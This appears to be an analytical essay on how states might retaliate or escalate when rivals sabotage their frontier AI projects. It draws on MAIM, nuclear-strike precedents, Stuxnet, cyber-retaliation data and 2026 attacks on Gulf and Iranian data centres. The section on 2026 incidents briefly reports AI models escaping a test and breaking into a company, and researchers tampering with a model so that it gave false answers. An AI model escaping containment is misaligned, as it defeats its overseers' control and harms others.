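# Retaliation and Counter-Escalation by States Whose AI Projects Are Attacked

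## What an attack on an AI project is, and what replies it leaves open

Governments increasingly treat the most advanced artificial intelligence as a matter of national security, and some strategists expect rival states to attack one another's attempts to build it. Most of their writing is about who would strike first, by what means, and whether the threat of a strike would keep everyone cautious. But whether the conflict stays small will depend heavily on how the attacked state responds.

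An AI project is a state-run or state-backed effort to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It includes the staff, chips, data centres, power supply and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Sabotage is deliberate damage to any of these by cyber, covert or military means. Spying on a project and imposing sanctions that keep chips away from it can both hurt it badly, but neither is sabotage.

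### A corrupted training run

Suppose a state has spent four months training its largest model. The model turns out much weaker than the engineers had forecast, and they check their records and find that somebody altered part of the training data. The intelligence service is fairly confident that a rival was responsible. Nobody outside the government and the project knows about the tampering yet.

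If the service is right that the rival altered the data, this is sabotage. If the victim then corrupts a training run in the rival's own project, that is retaliation, which is harm that one state does to another in the belief that the other attacked first. It is still retaliation if a disgruntled employee altered the data and the rival did nothing.

Counter-escalation is a reply more intense, or wider in scope, than the attack it answers. Vertical escalation uses more force in the same theatre and against the same kind of target. For example, the victim might blow up the rival's data centre instead of spoiling one training run. Horizontal escalation extends the conflict to new regions, sectors or countries. The victim could leave the rival's AI alone and target its shipping, or its companies in a third country. A state can also do both at once.

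Calling one attack "more intense" than another requires a common measure, and there isn't much of one for attacks on AI. A four-month setback might end the victim's lead, cost it a great deal of money, or do no lasting harm if the engineers kept a clean earlier copy of the model. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, finds it unclear where states draw their red lines on AI, and leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. A victim may therefore retaliate in a way it sincerely considers equal to the original attack, while the rival may just as sincerely consider it far larger.

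*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is the best-known account of such attacks. They reason by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it, so the rivals will disable its project before it finishes, and a state that expects this will not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and hold that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and very hard to protect. Their escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres (which they think are probably unnecessary), and finally broader hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the ladder known to one another, build data centres far from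 cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service.

That ladder covers the attacker's options, and the proposal contains much less about how the victim might respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. They also expect some covert cyberattacks to bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". These two hopes are in tension, because a state whose training run has been corrupted will have trouble reading the attack correctly when the attacker has deliberately hidden it.

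Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call much the same situation "Threat of Sabotage" and rate its risk of war as high. Their open questions about the victim's side are whether sabotage would prompt further escalation, which actions are permissible after which provocations, and what de-escalation could look like. Whether the threat would deter anybody is disputed, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that it risks military escalation.

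### Six replies

The state whose training run was corrupted has roughly six ways to reply. They differ in what they hit, where, how openly, and how soon. The entries below are typical, and individual cases may differ.

| Reply | What it hits | Where | How openly | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the blow: make no harmful reply, or one too small to invite another round | Nothing, or something minor | Anywhere, if at all | Often quietly | At once, or never |
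| Reciprocal sabotage: retaliate in kind | The attacker's AI infrastructure and firms | The attacker's territory or its facilities abroad | Secretly by cyber means, openly by missile | Days for a missile strike, perhaps months for a hidden intrusion |
| Widen the conflict | Other sectors, such as shipping or energy | New regions or third countries | Mostly openly | Days to months |
| Act through a proxy: a militia, hacking group or other third party | Whatever the proxy can reach | Wherever the proxy operates | Deniably | When the sponsor chooses |
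| Rebuild faster and in secret | Nothing | At home, on dispersed or hidden sites | Secretly | Months to years |
| Shut out inspectors | Nothing physical, but outsiders lose sight of the project | At home | Openly | Days to weeks |

Only reciprocal sabotage, widening and proxy attacks are retaliation in the strict sense, since the other replies do the rival no direct harm. A state can also combine replies. For example, it might accept the loss in public and rebuild in secret, in which case outsiders would see only its restraint. The same may have happened in any historical case where the victim seems not to have responded.

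The choice of target affects whether the rival recognizes the reply as retaliation. A government that sabotages another state's training run and then loses one of its own can guess why, but if its tankers start catching fire, it may suspect another cause. Location also matters, because a reply that hits a third country gives that country a grievance and perhaps a reason to take sides or mediate.

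Secrecy lets both governments back away without explaining themselves to anyone, but the rival may think its loss was an accident and learn nothing from it. The timing of a reply is linked to attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack and how confident that judgement is. In the example, the service is only fairly confident, and a reply within the week would have to rely on that evidence. Waiting six months may allow a reply based on better evidence, but by then the rival may not connect it with its own attack and may take it for a new attack.

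A state can respond to an attack by shutting out inspectors only if inspectors have access to begin with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programs, but inspections of rival states' AI projects remain largely a proposal. MAIM is one of the schemes that would rely on them, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. A victim that answered sabotage by shutting inspectors out would remove one of the things meant to keep the standoff calm.

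Which reply makes sense depends on what the government wants from it. It may want to deter the next attack, in which case the rival has to know who retaliated and why. A similar aim is to stop an attack that is still under way. This was the aim of Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, when he promised in December 2026 to make the American blockade of Iranian ports do the United States more harm than good, as IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reported.

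A victim may also retaliate to regain its relative position. If the attack set its project back four months, it can restore the balance by setting the rival's back four months too. This works better if the rival never finds out, although sabotage that stays secret cannot deter further attacks.

A government may also retaliate to satisfy voters, officers, party colleagues or allies who have heard about the attack and expect a response. For this purpose the reply has to be visible, and the damage it does matters less, so a conspicuous strike on an empty site might be enough. The government can ignore this purpose while the corrupted run stays secret, but a leak to a newspaper would change that, even though the damage to the model would be the same.

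### Whether it has already happened

Several incidents of 2026 only superficially resemble state sabotage of an AI project. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test, broke into an AI company in July. In September the American developer Anthropic accused seven laboratories in China of extracting the abilities of its Claude models to improve their own, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the accusation is true, the laboratories copied from Anthropic's project without damaging it.

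The security firm Eclypsium came closer to the running example in a demonstration. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes how the firm's researchers tampered with a working model so that it gave false answers. Eclypsium says that China, Russia and the United States could do the same. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used, replied that strong memory protections can block the attack. In March, Iranian drones openly attacked and damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf, during a war that had begun over other things.

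None of these is a clear case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier project, but there may have been one. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage easier to hide, and a victim that found out might keep quiet.

### The cases

Evidence about replies therefore has to come mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes and from the long conflict between Iran and its enemies. The main cases before 2026 are these:

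- **7 June 1981.** Israeli aircraft destroy Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was about to finish.
- **6 September 2007.** Israeli aircraft destroy a building at al-Kibar in Syria. The IAEA later judges that it was very likely a reactor; Syria denies it.
- **2010.** Security researchers discover Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at an Iranian plant. Barnett and Scher count American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme among the precedents for sabotaging AI.
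- **April and October 2024.** Iran and Israel strike each other's territory directly. A strike on an Iranian consular building in Syria, for which Iran blames Israel, sets off the April round: Iran fires drones and missiles, and Israel answers with a small strike. In October Iran fires ballistic missiles and Israel hits military sites.
- **13–24 June 2025.** Israel attacks Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists. The United States bombs three nuclear sites, Iran fires missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire follows a day later.

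The war of 2026 has been longer and more confused. American and Israeli forces began it on 28 February, during talks over Iran's nuclear programme, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the outset. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil trade. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and President Trump declared a naval blockade on 12 April, as The American Conservative's *Ceasefire Day 5* reports.

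Iran announced on 17 April that the Strait of Hormuz was open again, but resumed firing on ships when Trump kept the blockade. By then, according to WSOC-TV's *Iran doubles down on closing the Strait of Hormuz*, the war had killed at least 3,000 people in Iran, more than 2,290 in Lebanon and 23 in Israel, along with 13 American service members and more than a dozen people in Gulf Arab states.

A memorandum in June was meant to lift both blockades, but accounts differ on who signed it. Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026), a newsletter article without a named author, reports that Trump and Iran's president signed it on 17 June, while the head of Iran's security council says that Vice President Vance signed. Tankers carrying Iranian oil did begin to leave the blockade zone, as Arab News' *Iranian tankers exit US blockade zone ahead of peace talks*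 (2026) reported.

By 27 June the two sides were exchanging strikes again, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). The agreement collapsed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships that it said had breached the terms, and Global Rift reports that the blockade returned within a week. In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026), but no settlement followed.

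In early December the US Navy was still blockading Iran's ports and escorting tankers through the strait. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* reported that American forces continued to strike Iranian targets occasionally, in operations that Washington called limited or defensive. Iran was threatening to stop all oil exports from the Gulf, and to hit American-owned data centres if full-scale fighting resumed. Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that Qatar, one of the mediators, insisted that communications with both sides continued. Each government presents its restrictions on shipping as a response to the other's, so there is no agreed point at which counter-escalation began, even though most of the events are public.

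These cases are imperfect evidence about how states would respond to attacks on AI projects. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's leadership as well as its military, and a government fighting to survive will do things that a government with a ruined training run would not. The war is therefore evidence of which targets Iran chose once it was retaliating, but not that the loss of an AI project would provoke retaliation on that scale. Iraq, Syria and Iran also faced much stronger opponents and had no nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM concerns superpowers that can do each other enormous harm. That difference might make a victim more willing to retaliate, or more afraid to.

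Stuxnet is the closest match to the running example, because the attackers hid it and for a time Iranian engineers could not tell why their centrifuges were failing. But centrifuges are harder to replace than compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A developer can copy its model weights, move work to another site and buy more chips, if anyone will sell them. A state cannot move uranium enrichment as easily, and few suppliers would sell it new centrifuges.

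This suggests that the victim of an attack on an AI project could often recover sooner, and might feel less need to hit back. The difference shrinks for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. A state under export controls might find a wrecked cluster about as hard to replace as Iran found its centrifuges.

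## Absorbing the blow or answering with a limited strike

A government that can repair the damage quickly still has to decide whether to let the attack pass. Retaliation may discourage the next attack and satisfy people at home, but the rival may hit back in turn. A simple inequality captures the trade-off. The victim retaliates if

D + H > q × K

D is the value of the deterrence that retaliation would gain, H is the domestic gain, q is the chance that the rival counter-retaliates, and K is the victim's loss if it does. D, H and K can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for all three.

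If D = 4, H = 2 and K = 10 for the state with the corrupted training run, retaliation is worth 6. When the chance of counter-retaliation is 0.5, the expected loss is 5 and the state strikes. When the chance is 0.7, the expected loss is 7 and the state absorbs the blow. The decision changes at 0.6, which is (D + H) / K. No intelligence service can estimate such a chance to within a tenth, so two competent advisers with the same evidence could easily recommend opposite responses.

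The formula omits the ground a victim regains by setting back the rival's project, and whatever the reply uses up, such as a hidden way into the rival's network that works only once. It assumes that the victim knows who attacked. It also uses averages, and an average loss of 10 could mean a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 10% chance of losing 91. A government that fears war above all else would hold back well short of the point where the formula favors restraint. The formula also doesn't separate the leader, who gets most of H, from the country as a whole, which bears K.

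The biggest omission is that retaliation can vary in size, and each size has its own values. Suppose a small strike, announced in advance, gains only 1 in deterrence but the full 2 at home, and carries a 0.1 chance of the same counter-retaliation. The state gains 3 and has an expected loss of 1, which leaves it 2 ahead. The larger reply left it 1 ahead when q was 0.5 and 1 behind when q was 0.7. On these numbers the small strike is the best choice in both cases, and Iran has made something like that choice several times. Syria made no military reply in 2007.

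### Syria after al-Kibar

Seven Israeli warplanes destroyed the building at al-Kibar. According to Spector and Cohen's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, the CIA later identified it as a nearly completed reactor that Syria had been building in secret since 2001 with North Korean help. The agency had only "low confidence" that Syria was pursuing nuclear weapons, because it had not found the other facilities a weapons programme would need.

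Syria was the first to announce the raid. *An Israeli Watershed* (2008) recounts that Israel refused to confirm that its aircraft had taken part. Nearly a month later, President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the jets had hit an unmanned military facility and that Syria was still considering its response, which need not be "missile-for-missile" and could be political. The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria still weighs retaliation for Israeli raid* reported his remarks and a warning from officials in Damascus that they would meet another strike with guerrilla tactics like those of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied to Syria. By threatening to retaliate for a future attack instead of the one that had happened, Syria tried to recover some deterrence without risking counter-retaliation, and no known military reply followed.

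Silence about the reactor suited Assad. According to Ben Menachem's *Assad's Deafening Silence on That Nuclear Reactor*, he had hidden it from nearly all of his senior officials and never admitted to more than an army building under construction. Few Syrians knew they had lost anything worth avenging, so H in the inequality was small. An admission would also have revealed that Syria had been building a reactor without declaring it to the IAEA.

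It suited Israel as well. *The Attack on Syria's al-Kibar Nuclear Facility* (Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, 2009) notes that in 1981 Israel boasted about Osirak before the pilots were home. In 2007 it stayed quiet, so Assad had no public humiliation to answer. Its military censor did not confirm that a raid had taken place until 2 October, according to RUSI's *Israeli Attack on Syria*, and Israel acknowledged destroying a reactor only in 2018.

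Al-Kibar shows that a state can lose a strategic project, know who destroyed it, and decide to accept the loss. Secrecy may have kept the peace, but the case cannot establish that, because Syria was much weaker than Israel and might have held back whatever the Israelis said. Iraq did not strike back after Osirak either, even though Israel boasted of the attack, but Iraq was already at war with Iran.

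An attack on an AI project would be harder to hide in one respect. A few trusted people knew about Syria's reactor, whereas a frontier developer may have hundreds of staff who would notice that the largest model was four months late. But training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the government could plausibly tell them that this one had too.

### Iran's announced strikes

Iran could not pretend that nothing had happened, because its enemies had killed well-known commanders and bombed closely watched sites. It replied with strikes that were equally public. Most of the figures for 2020 and 2025 below come from *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (Parry, Reddy and colleagues, 2025).

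| Iran's strike | What provoked it | What Iran fired | Warning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020, on bases in Iraq used by American forces | The United States killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani | 15 to 22 ballistic missiles | Enough for troops to reach bunkers | At least 64 American service members injured |
| April 2024, on Israel | A strike on an Iranian consular building in Syria | About 170 drones and 150 missiles | Iran says it gave neighbouring states 72 hours; an American official denied this | One child badly wounded, light damage to an air base |
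| October 2024, on Israel | The killing of the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah and of an Iranian general | Between 180 and 200 ballistic missiles | Little or none from Iran | One man killed in the West Bank, damage to an air base |
| June 2025, on Al Udeid air base in Qatar | American bombing of three nuclear sites | 14 ballistic missiles | Passed on through Qatar | No casualties, one communications dome destroyed |

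The attack on Al Udeid is the clearest case of a limited reply. Qatar closed its airspace beforehand and said nobody was on the base when the missiles arrived. Satellite pictures from the week before show that aircraft parked in the open had already left. American and partner forces shot down 13 of the 14 missiles. President Trump said they let the last one go because it was heading nowhere dangerous, but PBS later reported that the attack had hit a dome housing a $15 million communications terminal. The Pentagon called the damage minimal, and the rest of the base looked largely untouched.

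Iran made sure that its public could see a proportionate response. The secretary of its Supreme National Security Council claimed that Iran had fired one missile for each bomb the Americans had dropped on its nuclear sites. Iran also signalled that it was ready to step back, Rising, Gambrell and Lidman (2025) reported that day. Trump had warned that he would respond if Iran harmed American personnel. By striking an evacuated base, Iran could be seen to hit back without harming them. Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel five hours after the attack.

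Iran's strikes on Israel in 2024 look less restrained. In April it launched over 300 drones and missiles, which did little harm because Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them (99 per cent, according to Israel's military). Iran's mission to the United Nations did declare the matter closed while the drones were still in the air, and Iran played down the small Israeli strike that followed. In October, however, Iran used only ballistic missiles, which arrive within minutes, and many more got through.

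An article in War on the Rocks describes "performative, de-escalatory strikes" as a new rung on the escalation ladder, above an ordinary crisis and below conventional war. It says such strikes rely partly on the quality of the defender's air and missile defences. A state making one therefore depends on the enemy's air-defence crews to help limit the damage. Had those crews done worse in April 2024, Iran's attack could have killed many people, and Israel would hardly have limited its response to a single air-defence site. The margin can be thin, as in 2020, when Iran's strike injured dozens of Americans despite the warning. Trump chose not to respond then either.

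It is hard to tell whether Iran held back by choice or out of weakness after the Israeli attack of 26 October 2024. Israel hit air defences and missile factories and killed at least four soldiers. Ali Khamenei said that Iranians should neither exaggerate the attack nor play it down. Officials promised a response, but none came before Israel attacked again the following June. By then Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, which Iran had relied on to threaten Israel from Lebanon. Another round would have hurt Iran more than the last one, so its government would have behaved in much the same way whether it was choosing restraint or was too weak to respond.

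Parry and colleagues note that Israeli air strikes had reduced the number of missiles Iran could launch at once, although they could not tell whether the strikes had also affected its shorter-range missiles. Iran may therefore have been forced to limit the size of its salvo at Al Udeid, but it chose to give a warning and to target an evacuated base.

The 2026 war is further evidence that weakness alone does not stop a state from retaliating. Iran was weaker in March 2026 than in October 2024, but it still fired at Israel and the Gulf states, probably because a government already fighting for its survival has little reason to fear counter-retaliation.

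A performative strike would be difficult to carry out by cyber means. A government can warn its rival of a missile strike and still carry it out visibly, but if it warns that it is about to enter a particular network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. A victim of AI sabotage that wanted a visible and limited reply would probably have to use physical force or economic pressure, and it would be the first side to do so.

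### How often states answer a cyberattack

The sabotage of an AI project would probably begin with a cyberattack. A Cato Institute paper lists 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, using a dataset maintained by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. The victim made a cyber reply within a year to 89 of them, or about a third. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly overloading a server, and another 25 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Replies tended to match the severity of the original attack or fall below it. On a scale where 7 and above means lasting national damage and deaths, none scored higher than 6.

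These figures count only cyber replies, so a state that answered with sanctions, criminal charges or an air strike would be recorded as not having responded. They also omit operations that both sides kept secret, and a victim that hides an attack may well hide its retaliation too. Still, if cyberattacks regularly led to spirals of escalation, some of them would have been hard to conceal.

States can also answer a physical attack with a cyberattack. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of attacks overloaded the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and government bodies. The Cato Institute paper treats this as a way for Russia to vent its anger without firing missiles at Turkish bases.

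In *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) studied how decision-makers react to cyberattacks in a crisis by using wargames, which let researchers vary one thing at a time. In one game, which two of the three had reported on earlier, 400 people read a briefing about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers and chose a response. Just over half were students, and 100 were in the armed forces. The researchers split the players into four groups of 100, which differed in whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations and whether the players could use them.

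Only 20 of the 400 players wanted to escalate, and they were spread fairly evenly over the four groups. About half wanted a proportional response, and 170 wanted to calm things down. The groups differed more in the specific measures they chose. Among players who believed the rival was using cyber operations and had no cyber options of their own, 48 chose a package more forceful than the average for the whole game, compared with 29 among players who faced the same rival but had cyber options. It may therefore be safer for the victim of a cyberattack to have a quiet way to respond.

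Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the Naval War College, reviewed the college's strategic games from 2011 to 2016 and described them for the Council on Foreign Relations. Each game had 150 to 200 American experts and senior officials, who could use any instrument of national power. In *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018), she concluded that the war-gaming evidence overall showed no sign of escalation in response to cyber operations. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports a similar pattern in surveys, where Kreps and Schneider found the public less willing to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects.

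So governments, players and voters all seem inclined to put up with cyberattacks, and they may put up with too many. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game in which players first chose an action, then heard any threats from the others, and then could change their minds. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, those planning a cyberattack were just as likely to back down as those planning a physical one. Yet players made threats against cyberattacks far less often, as if they thought such attacks inevitable. If real governments make the same mistake, they are underrating D.

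### Whether a lost lead would be different

This evidence may be a poor guide to attacks on AI projects, because past cyberattacks were rarely worth a war and a lost lead in AI might be. Most of the 272 operations were espionage or brief disruption, and only about 15 per cent tried to degrade or destroy anything. States had little reason to escalate over a defaced website. A government that saw a rival's AI dominance as a threat to its survival, as MAIM assumes, would treat the loss of four months as far more serious.

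Two works on cyber conflict give the objection some support. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, distinguishes the general relations between rivals from the conditions of a crisis. Years of restraint in general relations tell us little about how rivals will behave in a crisis. Healey and Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the geopolitical situation, and that the restraint so far may owe a lot to the relative peace among great powers since 1991. Neither work is about AI, but their reasoning suggests that this restraint would fail in a race for a decisive lead between two hostile superpowers.

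If H stays at 2 and K at 10 in the inequality, but the value of deterring another attack rises from 4 to 9, retaliation is worth 11 and the state strikes even if it is certain that the rival will hit back. But higher stakes could also raise K. A rival that thinks its own survival depends on AI will hit back harder, and if K doubles to 20, the state absorbs the blow whenever q is above 0.55. The objection is right that the cyber record cannot be carried over to AI, but higher stakes would not necessarily make a victim more likely to retaliate.

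Attacks on nuclear programmes are a better guide to how states respond when the stakes are high. Although Syria and Iran both prized their programmes, Syria did not retaliate for the loss of a reactor it had spent years on. Iran responded to Stuxnet at the time only with cyberattacks well short of war. But both states were weaker than their attackers, and nobody has yet seen how a superpower responds when an equal sabotages a programme on which the superpower believes its future depends.

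### Accusing instead of striking

A government that doesn't want to go to war or stay silent can publicly accuse the attacker. On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a long hacking campaign against the National Time Service Center, which generates and distributes China's standard time. The ministry said the NSA had stolen data from staff members' phones since 2022, got into the centre's computers, and tried to reach its high-precision timing system in 2023 and 2024. It warned that damage there could have disrupted communications, finance, power and transport. The American embassy did not confirm or deny the charge, but called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

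The ministry described spying and perhaps preparation for sabotage, but no damage, and it claimed to have cut the intrusion off. An accusation normally tells the public about an attack it would otherwise never have heard of, which makes it harder for the government to do nothing. By announcing that the attack had failed, the ministry could look vigilant without having to retaliate. The United States gains something similar when it charges Chinese hackers whom it has little hope of arresting.

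An accusation probably deters less than a strike would. It mainly shows the rival that the victim can detect this kind of intrusion and is willing to embarrass the intruder. But it carries very little risk of counter-retaliation, and the victim can still reply in secret as well. According to the Cato Institute paper, the Obama administration covertly retaliated for Chinese hacking while the two governments negotiated their 2015 agreement to limit the theft of commercial secrets. Outsiders cannot tell whether China did anything about the time centre beyond complaining.

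Accusing the attacker has a particular drawback when the target is an AI project. To make the accusation convincing, the government would have to say something about what the attacker reached and how much harm it did. That would tell every other rival how far along the project was and where it was weak.

### When an AI power should absorb the blow

Absorbing the blow makes most sense when the setback is short. If the engineers kept a clean copy of the model from shortly before the tampering, they may lose only a few weeks. Retaliation might save them a few more weeks by preventing a second attack, but they could get much of the same protection by checking the training data more carefully and closing the route the attacker used, so D is small. D is larger if the attacker has many other ways in and the defenders cannot find them.

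Doubtful attribution is another reason to wait, since striking the wrong state deters nobody and makes a new enemy.

The third condition is that the attacked state keeps its lead. A state that is twelve months ahead and loses four is still eight months ahead, and counter-retaliation against its data centres could wipe out the rest. It therefore has good reason to repair the damage and carry on. The same setback would put a state that was three months ahead a month behind. That state has less to protect and may think its position will only get worse if it waits, so it would probably retaliate more readily.

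This reasoning is risky because the leading state can repeat it after every attack. Three four-month setbacks would use up a twelve-month lead, even though each might have looked too small to fight over. A government that absorbs the first attack therefore needs to decide early how much of its lead it is prepared to lose, without being sure how large that lead is.

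## Striking back at the attacker's data centres and AI firms

A government that has lost as much of its lead as it will tolerate may try to take the same amount from its rival. Reciprocal sabotage, or retaliation in kind, looks like the obvious way to do it. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A state's position relative to its rivals matters more than its own rate of progress.
2. Setting the attacker back restores the victim's relative position.
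3. The attacker will see a reply in kind as proportionate, so it is less likely to escalate.
4. The attacker's AI infrastructure is exposed enough to hit.

The 2026 Iran war is good evidence that some AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack. Whether the victim would benefit from striking the attacker's infrastructure depends largely on how much compute each side had to begin with.

### Recovering lost ground

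Relative position matters most if the first state to reach some level of AI can dominate the others, as MAIM assumes. A four-month delay is then fairly harmless to a state if its rival is delayed just as long. But a government may also want AI for its own economy or hospitals, and delaying the rival does not make up for the four months those lose.

Trading attacks is worse for both states when they have a third competitor. Suppose two states are level and a third is four months behind them. One of the leaders sabotages the other, the victim replies in kind, and each loses four months. The victim has caught up with its attacker, but the third state has caught up with both, and another such exchange would leave them four months behind it.

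The reply also has to be the right size, which is hard to judge because the victim knows only roughly how far the corrupted training run set it back, and much less about the rival's project. A rival with spare chips and a clean copy of its model might be delayed by only a week when the victim was hoping for four months. A reply can also come too late. If the victim needs six months to get into the rival's network and the rival finishes its decisive model in five, the reply may still punish the rival, but it won't improve the victim's position.

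Even if an exchange of attacks does equal damage to both sides, a state that can buy chips freely will probably recover sooner than one under export controls. The state under export controls could therefore be further behind a year later than it was on the day of the attacks.

### What counts as "in kind"

Two states with similar projects could probably agree, very roughly, on what an equal reply would be. It is much harder when one has far more compute than the other. Suppose the larger state has 1,000,000 AI chips and the smaller has 100,000, and one of them destroys 50,000 of the other's. The victim can match either the number of chips or the share of the total:

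| Who lost 50,000 chips | Reply that destroys the same number | Reply that destroys the same share |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller state (half of its chips) | 50,000, or 5% of the larger state's chips | 500,000 |
| The larger state (5% of its chips) | 50,000, or half of the smaller state's chips | 5,000 |

Suppose one state has a million AI chips and its rival has 100,000. If the larger state loses 50,000 chips and destroys 50,000 in return, it could sincerely call the exchange even, although it would have lost a twentieth of its own compute and destroyed half of its rival's. To do as much relative harm as it suffered, the smaller state would have to destroy ten times as many chips as it lost, and the larger state would hardly regard that as proportionate.

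The smaller state can strike the larger state's data centres abroad, but doing so doesn't help its relative position much. Suppose the larger state has 1,000,000 chips, including 100,000 in foreign data centres within the smaller state's reach, and the smaller state has 100,000 in total. If the smaller state loses 50,000 chips and destroys all 100,000 within its reach in reply, it has destroyed twice what it lost, yet the larger state goes from having ten times as many chips to having 18 times as many (900,000 against 50,000). The reply might cost the larger state's companies a fortune, but it would restore the balance only if a crucial project were running at one of those sites.

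The same imbalance makes the smaller state hard to deter. It has so little compute to lose that the threat of a like-for-like strike may not frighten it. The larger state would then have to threaten something else, such as the smaller state's ports or leaders, so a policy of replying in kind can expand to other kinds of targets fairly quickly.

### Iran's first strikes on Amazon

Iran has little compute, while its main enemy has a great deal, some of it in the Gulf. Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to companies and governments. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

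A third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, and AWS reported a drone strike close to the building. But *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a claim by Iran's Fars News Agency that Iran targeted the site deliberately. These accounts could all be true if Iran aimed at the building and missed. Amazon probably knows better what hit its own property, and Iran had an obvious reason to present a near miss as a success.

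The attacks disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, then published a list of what the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, considered legitimate targets. According to RUSI, the list included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article published by Egypt Independent, describes an IRGC list of 29 technology targets in the region that also includes Palantir, which makes military software. These are probably the same list.

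### Strikes on Iranian data centres

On 11 March a missile hit a data centre of Bank Sepah, a state-run bank in Tehran that pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Gooya News' *حمله موشکی به دیتاسنتر بانک سپه، واکنش تند قرارگاه خاتم الانبیا* (2026) reports that the bank confirmed the strike and blamed the United States and Israel, and that Iranian state media reported that at least one employee died. The Yeshiva World's *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center* reports that an apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah and another state-run lender the day before.

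It isn't obvious what would have counted as a reply in kind to this strike. Egypt Independent treats the American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's attacks on data centres. Iran's military command treated the strike on Bank Sepah as an attack on a bank, and a spokesman announced that banks and financial institutions linked to the United States or Israel were now legitimate targets. Each view is reasonable, because the building was both a data centre and a bank. An attack on a frontier AI project could be just as ambiguous, since the project may be at once a company, a military supplier and a source of national pride.

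The war's closest thing to an attack on a state's AI project was the bombing of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran in early April. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), citing Fars, dates the strike to the evening of Sunday 5 April. Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) puts it before dawn on 6 April, so it probably happened overnight. Satellite pictures still showed damage on 12 June. The university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the bombing had hit an AI centre that had spent two years training Persian-language models. He thought the attackers did not want Iran to have the technology. The United States and Israel say they aimed at military capabilities and infrastructure connected with the war.

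The site housed Iran's state-backed national AI platform. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران* reports that an Iranian vice president had said the previous November that every AI project in the country was tied to the platform. It had produced more than 20 language models, and Iran expected to raise its capacity to 400 petaflops during 2026 (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). If Iran was counting the low-precision arithmetic usual in AI, that capacity equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far below the well over 100,000 chips that frontier developers use.

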